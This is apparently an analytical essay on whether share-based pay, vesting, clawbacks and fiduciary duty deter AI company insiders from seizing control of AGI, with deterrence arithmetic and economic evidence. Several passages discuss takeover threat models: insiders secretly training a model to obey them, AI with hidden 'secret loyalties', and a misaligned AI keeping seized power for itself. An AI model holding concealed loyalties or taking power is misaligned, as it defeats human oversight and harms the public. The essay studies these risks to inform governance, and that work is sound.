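# Do equity and pay still constrain AI company insiders when control of AGI is worth more than wealth?

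## Pay, control and the people inside AI companies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. The companies trying to build it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pay their people largely in shares. They rely on the threat of losing those shares, along with some legal duties, to constrain founders, executives and researchers. How well that works depends on what those people want. The prospect of losing $90 million of unsold shares could deter a researcher from breaking the company's rules, but it might not deter a founder who could decide whose instructions the world's most capable AI system follows, what it refuses and who may use it. The founder could think that control was worth losing far more than $90 million.

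The researcher is invented, but her sum is realistic. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. At that price staff holdings came to roughly $44 million per employee, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, and at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more. Most employees held less than the average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, estimates that up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees held more than $10 million, so nearly half held less. Staff other than the founders could sell a tenth of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The researcher would then still be unable to sell about $50 million of her stock.

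### Whose agents are they?

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a job to an agent, who usually knows more about the work and may want something else. For example, shareholders want profit, but the manager they hired wants a bigger company or a quieter life. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025), a law article about AI systems that act for their users, names a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling as the classic treatment and lists the conventional remedies: design the agent's incentives, monitor the agent, and enforce the rules. Under American agency law, an agent must act for the principal and "subject to the principal's control". An insider (a founder, executive, director or employee with influence over the company's systems or decisions) who takes control for himself is no longer an agent in that sense, and there may be nobody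 left who can apply the remedies.

At an AI company, it is not obvious who the principal is, though the usual answer is shareholders. OpenAI's business is governed by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The business is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit is also a large owner, with a planned stake that OpenAI put at more than $100 billion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three interests the company must balance: those of its stockholders, of the people its conduct materially affects, and of humanity in the long run. It also describes a trust with "financially disinterested trustees" that can generally elect a majority of the board.

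That makes the public a principal on paper, but one with very little power to enforce its position. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains that people outside a public benefit corporation have no right to sue over how directors strike the balance, and that with a nonprofit, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can go to court. Pay in shares ties an insider to the share price, which is what shareholders care about. It ties her to the trust or the public only when their interests happen to move the price the same way.

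### Four levers

The first lever is equity, a share in the ownership of the company. Staff often receive it as options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. According to Cameron's account of the company's filing, Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, so each was worth about $80 at the listing price. They would have been worth nothing if the company had failed. Equity is meant to prevent shirking, because people work harder and care more about the result when they own some of it. It is less effective against recklessness. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that salaried staff tend to prefer a stable employer, while staff with a large possible upside have reason to favour riskier and more profitable choices.

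Vesting is the schedule by which granted shares become the employee's own, usually over several years. Employees who leave early lose their unvested shares, which discourages them from quitting or doing anything that might get them fired. But the chapter argues that conditions on stock that vests in three years will not restrain a researcher who is helping to create a danger that will appear only decades from now, and that a much longer schedule would deter recruits.

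Even vested shares are hard to spend while a company is private, so some companies organise tender offers, in which staff may sell shares to investors. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Sellers had to have held their shares for two years, and nobody could sell more than $30 million. About 75 people reached that limit, so they received roughly a third of the money. A company can also buy the shares itself, as OpenAI did in August 2026, when it spent $7 billion on its employees' stock, according to Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*. Every such sale shrinks the seller's forfeitable stake, the part of a person's wealth that the company or a court could still take away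 after misconduct, because cash in a bank account is much harder for an employer to reach than stock on its own books.

Clawbacks let a company take back pay or shares it has already awarded, typically when a bonus was based on accounts that later turn out to be wrong. They are meant to stop people from profiting from fraud or reckless bets before the losses appear. Without a clawback, an executive who has sold their vested shares has little left at stake.

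The fourth lever is fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors and officers to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. It exists mainly to stop carelessness and self-dealing, such as steering a contract to one's own firm. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the shareholders, who can sue, while directors of a nonprofit owe it to the charity's purposes. Courts enforce loyalty more readily than they review judgment, and under the business judgment rule a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the same deference applies when directors of a public benefit corporation weigh profit against its mission. A director who makes a dangerous decision carefully and does not stand to profit from it therefore has a fairly strong defence.

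Companies, legislatures and courts developed all of these against theft, shirking and excessive risk. The offender usually wants money, or an easier life on the same money, so the penalty is the same kind of thing as the prize. This is no longer true if someone wants control of an AGI for its own sake. Whether a threatened loss deters such a person depends on how much they value control compared with what they could lose, and on their chance of success.

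### Three kinds of insider, three kinds of act

The answer depends on a person's role. Founders and chief executives already have control, meaning the power to decide what the company or its most capable systems do, through votes, office or technical access. Their financial stakes vary widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he owns no shares in the company. Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day* attributes this to OpenAI's nonprofit origins. Fore puts each of Anthropic's seven co-founders at about $19.9 billion. A rule that cancels shares is therefore a serious threat to those co-founders and almost none to Altman. Senior staff, meaning executives below the top and leading researchers, have less authority but often a great deal of technical access, and rivals will pay to hire them. An ordinary employee can usually decide little alone, but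 several hundred acting together can decide more.

The acts differ as much as the people do, and for each of them the same pay can pull both ways.

Vesting is meant to influence whether people leave or refuse an offer, but the money that gives them a reason to stay can also make it easier to leave. Fortune (2024) found that in OpenAI's December 2024 tender offer, current staff ranked ahead of former staff if too many people wanted to sell, which is a reason to stay. Each eligible current employee could also take out $10 million, which for most people is enough to stop needing the job.

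Insiders can also override the people meant to oversee the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, but he was back within days after staff threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the staff as "superstakeholders", whose large equity gave them a profit motive and whose scarce skills gave them the power to act on it. The chapter presents this account of their motives as speculation, but if it is even partly right, equity meant to bind employees to the company gave them a reason to override its board.

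The last act is secretly taking control of the AI, for instance by training a model to obey one person without the company's knowledge. The researcher's $90 million looks like a strong deterrent to joining such a scheme, since she would put all of it at risk. But if she only found out about the scheme, the same $90 million would give her a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it could cause a scandal and sink the share price. A company that relies on large unsold stakes to discourage plots should worry that they also discourage witnesses from coming forward.

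### Why control might be worth more than wealth

One argument is that money itself may matter less after AGI. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported that OpenAI, in a notice about its for-profit company, warned that investors might struggle to predict "what role money will play in a post-AGI world" and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies publish risk warnings to protect themselves from disappointed investors. The investors were not put off, and SoftBank led a round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The warning shows that the company thought the possibility worth putting in writing, but not that anyone there acts on it.

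One reply to the essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* says that people who say money won't matter after AGI mean that saving money to spend then is a bad strategy, not necessarily that money will vanish. That belief would be enough to weaken equity's constraint on an insider, because someone who expects little from a fortune held into the 2030s will not give up much today to protect it.

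The other argument is that control brings things that money cannot buy. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, distinguishes wants that resources can satisfy from positional preferences, which are about one's standing relative to others. If AGI leads to astronomical abundance, he writes, a person with ten solar systems could satisfy nearly all of the first kind of want as well as a person with a thousand galaxies. One slightly generous owner could provide everyone alive with that much by giving away a tenth of a percent. In that scenario, an insider who forfeited every share would still end up with more than she could use, though not with first place or the final say, so the threat of forfeiture would do little to deter her.

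A founder may want the final say for reasons other than vanity. He may believe that a rival would build the system carelessly or hand it to a government he fears, and no payment would compensate him for that. Bostrom himself does not rely on the prospect of an abundant future. He notes that it rests on assumptions that might fail, and that in the years before superintelligence it may not feel realistic enough to comfort people or dissuade them from desperate moves. People who do not fully believe in that future will go on caring about their shares. Some will also want to be richer than others and to see their wealth grow for its own sake.

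Wealth and control can be separated in practice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that leaders of the AI boom should be willing "to give away both their wealth and their power", naming the two separately. Fore reports that he and his co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. They hold their majority of the ordinary shareholder vote through a separate share with no economic rights, so they could give away all the money and keep that majority.

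### The case that shares will matter more

However, people who take AGI seriously increasingly expect money to keep mattering after it arrives. L Rudolf L (2024) makes this case in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Companies pay people because they need their labour. If AI can do the work instead, the owners of data centres, factories and software will need other people less, and those who have only their labour to sell will lose their bargaining power. Trammell and Patel (2025) go further in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that once capital is a true substitute for labour, approximately everything will eventually belong to the people who were wealthiest at the transition or their heirs, specifically those who save most and invest for the long run. They think essentially only a global, highly progressive tax on capital would prevent this. Trammell and Ho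 (2026) make a weaker claim in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, that capital's share of income may rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs survive.

AI company shares would be the best capital to own in such a world. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, sets out the argument that they might rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else and that the resulting ranking would then freeze, because nobody could work their way up and everyone would have equally good AI investment advice. A hundredfold rise would turn the researcher's $90 million into $9 billion. It would do the same to the threat of taking it away. Losing the shares would also be worse than any forfeiture today, since a dismissed executive can now find another job and earn a second fortune, and in the frozen economy she could not. (A ceiling on payouts would blunt the effect, and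 OpenAI began with one: returns to investors and staff above a set amount went to OpenAI's nonprofit.)

Insiders' behaviour fits this view somewhat better than the first. In July 2026, when private trades implied a value of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic, almost no holder was willing to sell, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*. People who thought money would soon lose its meaning would presumably have sold their shares and spent the proceeds. But a listing was four months away, so holders had reason to wait whatever they believed about AGI. Other insiders had already sold. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out a total of $14 billion, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*. Those sales could equally reflect doubt about the shares or a wish to buy a house.

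Much of the disagreement is about whether owners will get to keep what they own. Capital could become far more valuable while the people who hold it on paper lose it, a worry behind the historical question in the title of *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*. Bostrom thinks that AGI companies may be more exposed to nationalisation or expropriation than defence contractors are, because they would combine enormous profits with few jobs and might be blamed for mass unemployment. He would spread ownership widely, across countries and among powerful people, so that many of them have a personal reason to defend it. Insiders have a great deal to lose by misbehaving if they expect courts and governments to keep honouring their shares, but those who doubt this have a reason to want a say in whose claims are honoured.

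## When the threat of losing money deters an attempt to take control

Suppose the researcher with $90 million of unsold shares works on her company's most capable model and sees a way to make it secretly obey her. Suppose also, for now, that she considers only what she could gain and lose. Whether she tries then depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that she succeeds, G the dollar value of success to her, L her forfeitable stake, and d the chance that, if she fails, she is caught and loses that stake.

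Trying brings her p × G on average. She fails with a chance of 1 − p, and failure costs her L only if someone acts on it, so the average cost is (1 − p) × d × L. The threat deters her when the gain is smaller than the cost:

p × G < (1 − p) × d × L

If an insider has a one-in-ten chance of gaining $1 million by trying to take control, for example, her average gain from trying is $100,000. If every failure is punished, she loses her stake nine times in ten, so the stake must be worth more than about $111,000 to deter her.

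Control of AGI would be worth far more than $1 million. If G is $1 trillion, a little less than the value private trades implied for all of Anthropic in July 2026, and d is still 1, the stake must exceed about $10.1 billion at a 1% chance of success and $111 billion at 10%. The $19.9 billion that Fore estimated for each of Anthropic's co-founders would be enough at 1%, if someone could take all of it, but far too little at 10%. The researcher's $90 million is less than a hundredth of the smaller sum. These figures assume that every failed attempt is punished. If half went unpunished, the required stakes would double.

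### Crime, bribes and bonds

In a 1968 article, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), the economist Gary Becker proposed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time. On this view, offenders need not have unusual motives, because their benefits and costs may differ from other people's. Becker counted an offender's gain as "monetary plus psychic", so the theory covers a wish for control as well as a wish for cash.

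Becker's p, however, is the chance of conviction, and his convicted offender is punished but keeps the proceeds, like a burglar who spends the loot and still goes to prison. An insider who tries to take over an AI gets nothing if the attempt fails and may be beyond anyone's reach if it succeeds, so the condition above applies the penalty only to failure.

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler 1974) applied the same reasoning to officials who take bribes. *Incentive Contracts* (Lazear 1986) describes one version of the idea, in which a politician posts a large bond on taking office and forfeits it if caught misbehaving. *Corruption Lecture* (Olken 2017) gives the arithmetic for a version that uses wages. An official caught taking a bribe loses his job and earns only what he can elsewhere. If q is the chance of detection, honesty pays as well as taking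 the bribe only if the job pays more than the alternative by at least (1 − q)/q times the bribe. With a 10% chance of detection, that premium is nine times the bribe. The employer can recover the premium by charging the official for the job at the start, and that payment works as a bond.

This is the same condition stated differently. An attempt with a 10% chance of success has a 90% chance of detection, so deterring it requires a stake of one-ninth of the prize, or $111 billion if the prize is $1 trillion.

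Almost no firm uses large bonds to deter slacking, although they could save the cost of supervision. Suppose slacking is worth $1,000 to a worker and the firm happens to catch one slacker in a hundred. The threat of losing a $100,000 bond would then keep everyone at work, with no supervisors at all. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) considers why firms don't do this. Workers rarely have the cash, an employer holding a large bond has a reason to invent an offence, and courts refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the loss. The paper gives most weight to two other reasons, which are that people dislike imposing punishments that seem disproportionate and that workers who have done nothing wrong resent the threat.

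Unvested stock acts as a bond that the company funds, so insiders don't need cash to post it, but the other obstacles remain. A failed plot might have cost the company very little, and a judge could see a contract that made an insider forfeit billions of dollars for it as the kind of penalty that courts strike down.

Firms monitor their workers instead, and an AI company that cannot raise L can likewise lower p by making attempts harder or raise d by investigating them better. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites advice from the think tank RAND to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems. The researcher's $90 million would be enough to deter her if controls brought her chance of success below about one in 11,000.

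Field studies of bribery and theft partly support the theory. Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in some Indonesian villages that were building roads. Missing money fell from about 28% of spending to 19%, so most of the theft continued even when an audit was certain. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but it was usually a breach of procedure or a missing receipt, which was not enough to convict anyone. The audits therefore made discovery likely but left d low. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors were not checking.

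Pay mattered too, but only alongside monitoring. Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of a 1996 crackdown in Buenos Aires hospitals, which Olken summarises, compared the prices that procurement officers paid for identical supplies. Before the crackdown, officers' salaries had no measurable effect on those prices. Once monitoring had begun and then eased somewhat, better-paid officers got lower prices, as one would expect if a good salary deters only those who might lose it. In these cases, though, the temptation was a modest sum that the employer could plausibly outbid.

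### What another dollar is worth

In the calculations so far, the trillionth dollar is worth as much as the first. Hardly anyone values money that way. An extra $10,000 could change the life of a person with no savings, but a billionaire would not notice it. Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts amounts of money into amounts of satisfaction. With logarithmic utility, a common choice, each tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Going from $10 million to $100 million adds as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion, although the second increase is ten times as many dollars.

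If each tenfold change in wealth counts equally, the researcher has a much higher deterrence threshold, the chance of success below which the attempt is not worth the stake. Suppose she has $10 million outside the company and $90 million that she could forfeit, and success would be worth $1 trillion. If she fails and is punished, she drops from $100 million to $10 million, which is one tenfold step down. If she succeeds, she goes from $100 million to $1 trillion, which is four steps up. If failure is certain to be punished, she is indifferent when 4 × p = 1 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. Her threshold is therefore 1/5, or 20%, compared with about 0.009% if each dollar counted equally.

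The table compares her with two other cases. In one, she has sold $40 million of her shares, a little less than the 45% that Anthropic's staff could sell in their first two windows (this ignores taxes). In the other, a much richer insider keeps most of their money outside the company.

| Insider | Outside the company | Forfeitable | Threshold if each dollar counts equally | Threshold with logarithmic utility |
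|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher before selling | $10 million | $90 million | 0.009% | 20% |
| Researcher after selling $40 million | $50 million | $50 million | 0.005% | 7% |
| Richer insider | $1 billion | $100 million | 0.01% | 1.4% |

The richer insider has more to forfeit than the researcher ever had. If each dollar counts equally, he is very slightly harder to tempt, but with logarithmic utility he is far easier to tempt, because forfeiture would take only about a tenth of his wealth. The researcher's own threshold falls by almost two-thirds when she sells, though she is no richer than before. A tender offer or a stock market listing therefore weakens the deterrent.

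High pay can also restrain people by reducing their desire for more money. Rasmusen (1992) calls this the "satiation" model and contrasts it with bonding, in which high pay works by giving people more to lose if they are dismissed. An insider who sells his shares removes the bond but keeps the money, so he remains satiated. That is somewhat reassuring if money tempts him, but much less so if he wants control, because having plenty of money does not obviously make a person want power less.

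The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of utility curve, and nobody knows which curve describes how a person values a trillion dollars. It may be better to compare the outcomes directly instead of in dollars. Suppose gaining control would be k times as good for an insider as losing the stake would be bad, and a failed attempt is certain to be punished by that loss. The attempt is then worthwhile for the insider if its chance of success is above 1/(1 + k). The researcher's k is 4 with logarithmic utility and about 11,000 if every dollar counts equally. A founder who wants control for its own sake could have any k. If his k is 100, a 1% chance of success is enough to make the attempt worthwhile for him.

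Some people may be easier to tempt than either curve implies, because they enjoy a gamble. In Becker's theory, offenders who like risk are deterred more by a given percentage rise in the chance of punishment than by an equal percentage rise in its severity, while the reverse is true of cautious offenders. Most founders of AI companies have already accepted long odds at least once. If that reflects a taste for risk, a company would deter them more effectively by making detection more likely than by putting more of their shares at stake.

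### Nobody can lose more than they have

Even if a company writes an enormous penalty into a contract, it can take only what the person owns. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a judgment in full "judgment-proof", and Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects deterrence in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. In his model of accidents, people who must pay for any harm they cause take no care if their assets are low enough. Above that level, they take more care the more they own.

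Shavell was writing about accidents, but people who act deliberately also can't lose more money than they have. If the researcher's contract could take her entire $100 million, and she valued every dollar equally, a 1% chance at anything above $9.9 billion would still be worth it to her. No clause could change that, because the contract would already take all her money.

For someone with logarithmic utility, the limit on what a contract can take away matters much less when the odds of success are low. Suppose that losing everything would reduce the researcher from $100 million to earning power worth $1 million, a drop of two tenfold steps. At a 1% chance of success, the prize would have to be 198 tenfold steps above her starting wealth to tempt her, which is larger than any possible prize. At an even chance, it would need to be only two steps up, so anything over $10 billion would outweigh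 even the harshest possible contract. A big enough prize can therefore always overcome a contract in principle, but in practice this matters mainly for people with good odds or an unusual appetite for control.

Shavell discusses several remedies. The state could require a minimum level of assets for anyone engaging in a risky activity, though at an AI company this would shut out most of the researchers and leave the work to the rich. It could require liability insurance, which works if insurers can observe how careful their customers are but backfires if they cannot, because insured people have less to lose. Insurers would struggle to observe a secret plot and would presumably refuse to cover one. The state could also regulate safety directly, hold other parties liable, or put people in prison.

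### Prison, reputation and conscience

The threat of prison isn't capped by a person's wealth, because someone with no money can still lose years of freedom. Becker calculates the monetary cost of a prison sentence by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value he places on the freedom and consumption he gives up. This total rises with what the prisoner could earn outside, so it is very large for a leading AI researcher. In the condition, it adds to L. If the researcher dreads a long sentence as much as a further tenfold fall in wealth, she has two tenfold steps to lose and four to gain, so her threshold with logarithmic utility rises from 20% to 33%.

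The threat of prison is real for some offences. *AI Security Priorities* mentions a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. It is less clear which law a person breaks by secretly training a model to obey them. Prison, like forfeiture, also does nothing about a successful attempt that puts the insider beyond the reach of the police.

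Losing a good reputation also adds to L, and it may raise d, because colleagues and recruiters act on weaker evidence than a court needs. But reputation deters people largely because it affects their future jobs. Lazear points out that workers have more reason to shirk as they near retirement, since dismissal then costs them less. Employers can respond by holding back pay until late in a career. An insider who expects AGI to do her job within three years is in much the same position as a 64-year-old colleague. She has few future employers to impress, so deterrence has to come from her shares instead.

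Conscience works differently from all of these, because a person who feels guilty about a takeover feels guilty whether or not it succeeds and whether or not anyone finds out. It therefore goes into the condition as a separate cost, c, that neither p nor d reduces:

p × G < (1 − p) × d × L + c

If each dollar is worth the same to the researcher and she has a 1% chance at $1 trillion, c must be about $9.9 billion to stop her. That means she would refuse to do this even for a guaranteed $9.9 billion. Plenty of people would not betray their colleagues and seize power over everyone else for any sum, so the rest of the calculation doesn't matter for them. Becker's theory allows for this, since it includes law-abidingness among the things that reduce offending.

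Conscience can also motivate an attempt to take control. If a founder feels obliged to act before a careless rival does, c is negative, and to deter him, the threat of forfeiture must outweigh his sense of duty as well as his ambition.

A company also can't assume that c stays constant as it raises L. University of Technology Sydney's *Honesty may be more efficient than incentives in organisations* (2026) summarises a paper arguing that heavy use of incentives can signal distrust and weaken honesty, so that the organisation needs still more oversight. Dickens and colleagues had similarly observed decades earlier that people will do many things when asked that they refuse to do when threatened. Harsh forfeiture terms that would deter only the few people who would otherwise misbehave may therefore not be worth the loss of honesty among everyone else.

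### The argument that pay must fail

A pessimist could put the case against pay as four premises:

1. Control of AGI is worth more to an insider than any stake the insider could lose.
2. Insiders believe this.
3. They could obtain that control.
4. If they succeed, nobody can punish them afterwards.

So, the argument concludes, no arrangement of pay can hold them back.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. If punishment is certain, a prize bigger than the stake only brings the threshold below 50%. For the conclusion to follow, "could obtain" has to mean that the insider's chance of success is above the threshold, which is a much stronger claim than that success is possible. Even on that reading, someone could reasonably dispute every premise.

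The value of control to an insider depends on how much better it is than the life she would have had anyway. If her company builds AGI and honours her shares, the researcher will be extremely rich without a plot, and control would add only rank and the final say. Some people would give up a great deal for those, and founders, controlling shareholders and bankers did so long before AI. But only an unusual person would care thousands of times more about gaining them than about losing a fortune.

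One insider who wants power may be enough to pose a threat, even though many do not appear to want it. Someone who went into AI research for the mathematics or the salary may regard deciding the fate of the world as a burden that would also make her enemies. For her, G is small and may even be negative. But people who want power have more reason than others to seek the jobs in which they could get it, so a company would be unwise to assume that a candidate for chief executive wants power as little as its typical employee does.

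The threat of losing money probably still deters most staff, because they have little chance of taking control. An engineer might have $90 million in shares at stake and a one-in-a-million chance of success. Even if she valued control at $1 trillion, and the last dollar as much as the first, that chance would be worth only $1 million on average, about a ninetieth of what she could lose. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the research group Forethought's work on how a few people could seize power with AI, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try. Most other insiders would need accomplices, at least until AI can do the accomplices' work. But Forethought also warns that AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A researcher who knew how to instil one might have much better odds than her rank suggests.

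An insider whose AI carries out a successful coup might not end up in charge. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out and could not easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. A misaligned system, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could then keep the power for itself. If there is a 50% chance of this, the insider's chance of gaining control is half the chance of a successful coup. An ambitious person might still discount the warning, especially if the model had always followed instructions.

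Success brings immunity if a takeover is immediate and complete, but a person could gain control of a company's model and lose it days later, when the government cuts power to the data centre. Suppose that other people have a 50% chance of reversing an initial success and punishing it like a failure. A 10% chance of seizing control is then only a 5% chance of keeping it, and the stake needed to deter an attempt at a $1 trillion prize falls from $111 billion to about $53 billion. That is still more than any contract could take from almost anyone. In this case, the ability to reverse the takeover provides most of the public's protection, and the insider's shares add little.

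The argument therefore fails for insiders in general, because most have little chance of taking control and many don't want to rule. It holds for a leader who has a real chance of success, a strong desire for control and little money that anyone can take away. Such a leader need not be an unusually bad person. Altman says he owns no OpenAI shares, so the threat of losing them could not hold him back, whatever his motives.

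### When shareholders would gain too

So far the insider has acted against the company, which has tried to stop her. But some attempts to escape control are made on the company's behalf. For instance, its managers might want to get free of a nonprofit parent that limits profits or a regulator that can delay a product. If they succeed, the share price rises, and every employee who owns shares is better off. Equity then belongs on the other side of the condition, as part of G.

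Suppose that the researcher's $90 million of shares would triple in value if the company escaped its overseers, and fall by 30% if it tried and failed. She would gain $180 million or lose $27 million. At a 30% chance of success, helping is worth about $35 million to her on average, if she values every dollar equally. If the risk to her career and her guilt together are as bad for her as losing $10 million, she helps. A colleague with only $9 million of shares faces the same odds, career risk and guilt, but his average gain is about $3.5 million, so he stays out of it. The larger stake makes misconduct more attractive. If the attempt succeeded, nobody would cancel her shares, because the people with the power to do so would have profited from what she did.

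Shavell's main example has the same structure. An electric utility with assets of $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. Its owners get all the savings if the plant runs safely, but can lose no more than the company's assets if there is an accident, so the company may build the plant even if it isn't worth the risk to everyone else. Paying the managers in shares would make them more eager to build it.

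One remedy is to penalise the company, so that its shares lose value when it misbehaves. Pommey (2026) studies firms in which a principal hires an agent to prevent accidents and the agent cannot pay the full penalty. Who pays then matters, and in some cases the best rule puts the whole penalty on the principal. For an AI company, this would mean fining the shareholders for an attempt to evade oversight instead of pursuing individual staff. In the researcher's case, a fine that raised total losses from a failed escape to 90% of the company's value would be just enough to make her average gain negative, so her shares would again give her a reason to behave.

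But a company can also be judgment-proof. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, which for the researcher is $90 million, against a possible gain of $180 million. Once the chance of a successful escape is above one in three, no fine on the company can deter her. Direct regulation and prison still work, since neither depends on what the company can pay. Shavell adds that regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to devise suitable rules, and here the regulator may be the overseer that the company is trying to escape.

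## What founders, controlling shareholders and bankers did before AI

The value an insider places on control is the least certain number in these calculations. Nobody has sold control of an AGI, so the nearest evidence comes from people who controlled something smaller, such as a start-up, a family conglomerate or a bank. Economists have estimated how much money some of them gave up to be in charge, and have examined whether the fear of losing a fortune made others more careful.

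### What founders pay to stay in charge

Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997. To raise money, he gave investors three of the five seats on its board, and the board then replaced him as chief executive. Computer Associates bought the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could never have created so much value himself, but he regretted the early decisions that had led to his removal. At his next company, New Relic, he used his own money for as long as he could, kept control of the board and stayed chief executive, even if that meant slower growth.

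Wasserman (2017) tells this story in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* to introduce a study of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups. His earlier article, *The founder's dilemma* (Wasserman 2008), had described the choice as one between being "rich" and being "king". To measure the cost of that choice, he used the companies' survey answers from 2005 to 2012. The typical company was about six years old, with 26 employees and $7 million raised. Wasserman gave each company one point for control if a founder was still chief executive and another if insiders held most of the board seats. He then compared the scores with the companies' values at their latest funding rounds.

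Companies were worth less when founders had more control. In Wasserman's results, a company was worth 14.6% or 18.0% less for each additional point of founder control. He reports the reduction as 17.1% to 22.0%, but those percentages are how much more a company was worth with one point less. The 14.6% estimate is more convincing because it comes from companies that answered more than once and compares each company with itself over time. In companies up to two years old, founder control did not measurably reduce value.

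The founders themselves were not necessarily poorer, because they may have kept a larger share of the company. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million under a new chief executive and $85.4 million under its founder. If he owns 30% either way, keeping the job costs him about $4.4 million. But if replacing him also means issuing shares to new investors, which cuts his stake to 25%, he is slightly richer if he stays. Wasserman did not measure founders' own wealth, but he found that founders who held the top job or controlled the board were no more likely than others to own most of the equity. This is some reason to doubt that a larger stake usually made up for the company's lower value.

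Founder control may also not be what lowered the value. The founder of a weak start-up can keep control because no good investor wants a say in it. Comparing a company with itself over time deals with this if the weakness is permanent, but start-ups change quickly. When a product begins to sell, the company becomes more valuable, attracts venture capitalists and outgrows its founder, perhaps all in the same year. Its value would then rise just as the founder lost his job, even if his departure contributed nothing. Wasserman also matched companies on factors including founders' experience, industry and location, and got similar results, but matching can only account for what the survey covered. He leaves open which way the causation runs.

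Some founders presumably kept control because they expected it to make them more money. A founder who thinks outside investors would ruin his company doesn't believe he is giving up money when he turns them away, and he may be right. Founders who had started a company before tended to have both more control and more valuable companies, so the trade-off between control and wealth is not the same for everyone.

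The earnings of the self-employed come closer to showing what people themselves give up to run a business. *Does entrepreneurship pay?* (Hamilton, 2000) found that most entrepreneurs started out earning less than they would have in a job, and that their earnings then grew more slowly. After ten years in business, the median gap was 35%. Low ability did not explain the gap, so Hamilton concluded that running a business has large benefits other than money.

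Part of the earnings gap appears only because self-employed people under-report their income. Wasserman notes that correcting for this shrinks the gap without closing it, and economists still disagree about its size. A median also doesn't reflect the small chance of becoming extremely rich, which may have attracted some of these people. Wasserman suspects that Hamilton's figures combine two groups, and that founders who put growth ahead of control may earn more than they would have as employees.

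Even if the entrepreneurs gave up the whole 35% to be their own boss, that loss is small next to what an insider at an AI company could forfeit. With logarithmic utility, a 35% fall in earnings lowers utility about a fifth as much as a tenfold fall, which is what the researcher suffers if she loses $90 million of her $100 million. The entrepreneurs might have accepted a larger loss, since what they gave up shows only the minimum that being their own boss was worth to them. They also mostly gained independence, rather than power over others. A plumber who works for himself no longer has a boss, but he has not gained power over anyone else and may not want any.

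### What buyers pay for a controlling block

Private benefits of control are gains that go to whoever controls a company and not to its other shareholders. Some are close to theft. A controlling shareholder might have the company buy slightly overpriced supplies from another firm he owns, or hear of a good investment through his position and make it with his own money. These benefits are hard to observe directly, because outside shareholders who could prove them in court could stop them. For large companies, economists can instead look at what buyers pay for control.

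The usual way to estimate what control of a company is worth, which Barclay and Holderness introduced in 1989, is to compare two share prices when someone sells a controlling block. The buyer of the block pays for a share of the company's future profits and for whatever control will bring. A person who buys a few shares on the stock exchange after the announcement pays only for a share of the profits she expects under the new owner, so the difference between the two prices is an estimate of the value of control.

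The working paper version of *Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales 2002) gives the example of the Ofer brothers, who bought 53% of Israel Corporation from the Eisenberg family in January 1999 at 508 shekels a share. The market price after the announcement was 363 shekels, so they had paid a 40% premium. Since they paid it on only 53% of the shares, control was worth about 21% of the value of the whole company.

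The published version, *Private benefits of control* (Dyck and Zingales 2004), covers 393 such sales in 39 countries. On average, control was worth 14% of a company's equity, with country averages ranging from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. The value can be negative because the owner of a large block has too much money in one company and may be blamed or sued if that company is failing. In the working paper, the American average was 1.8%, or 3.5% after a correction for the buyer's bargaining power.

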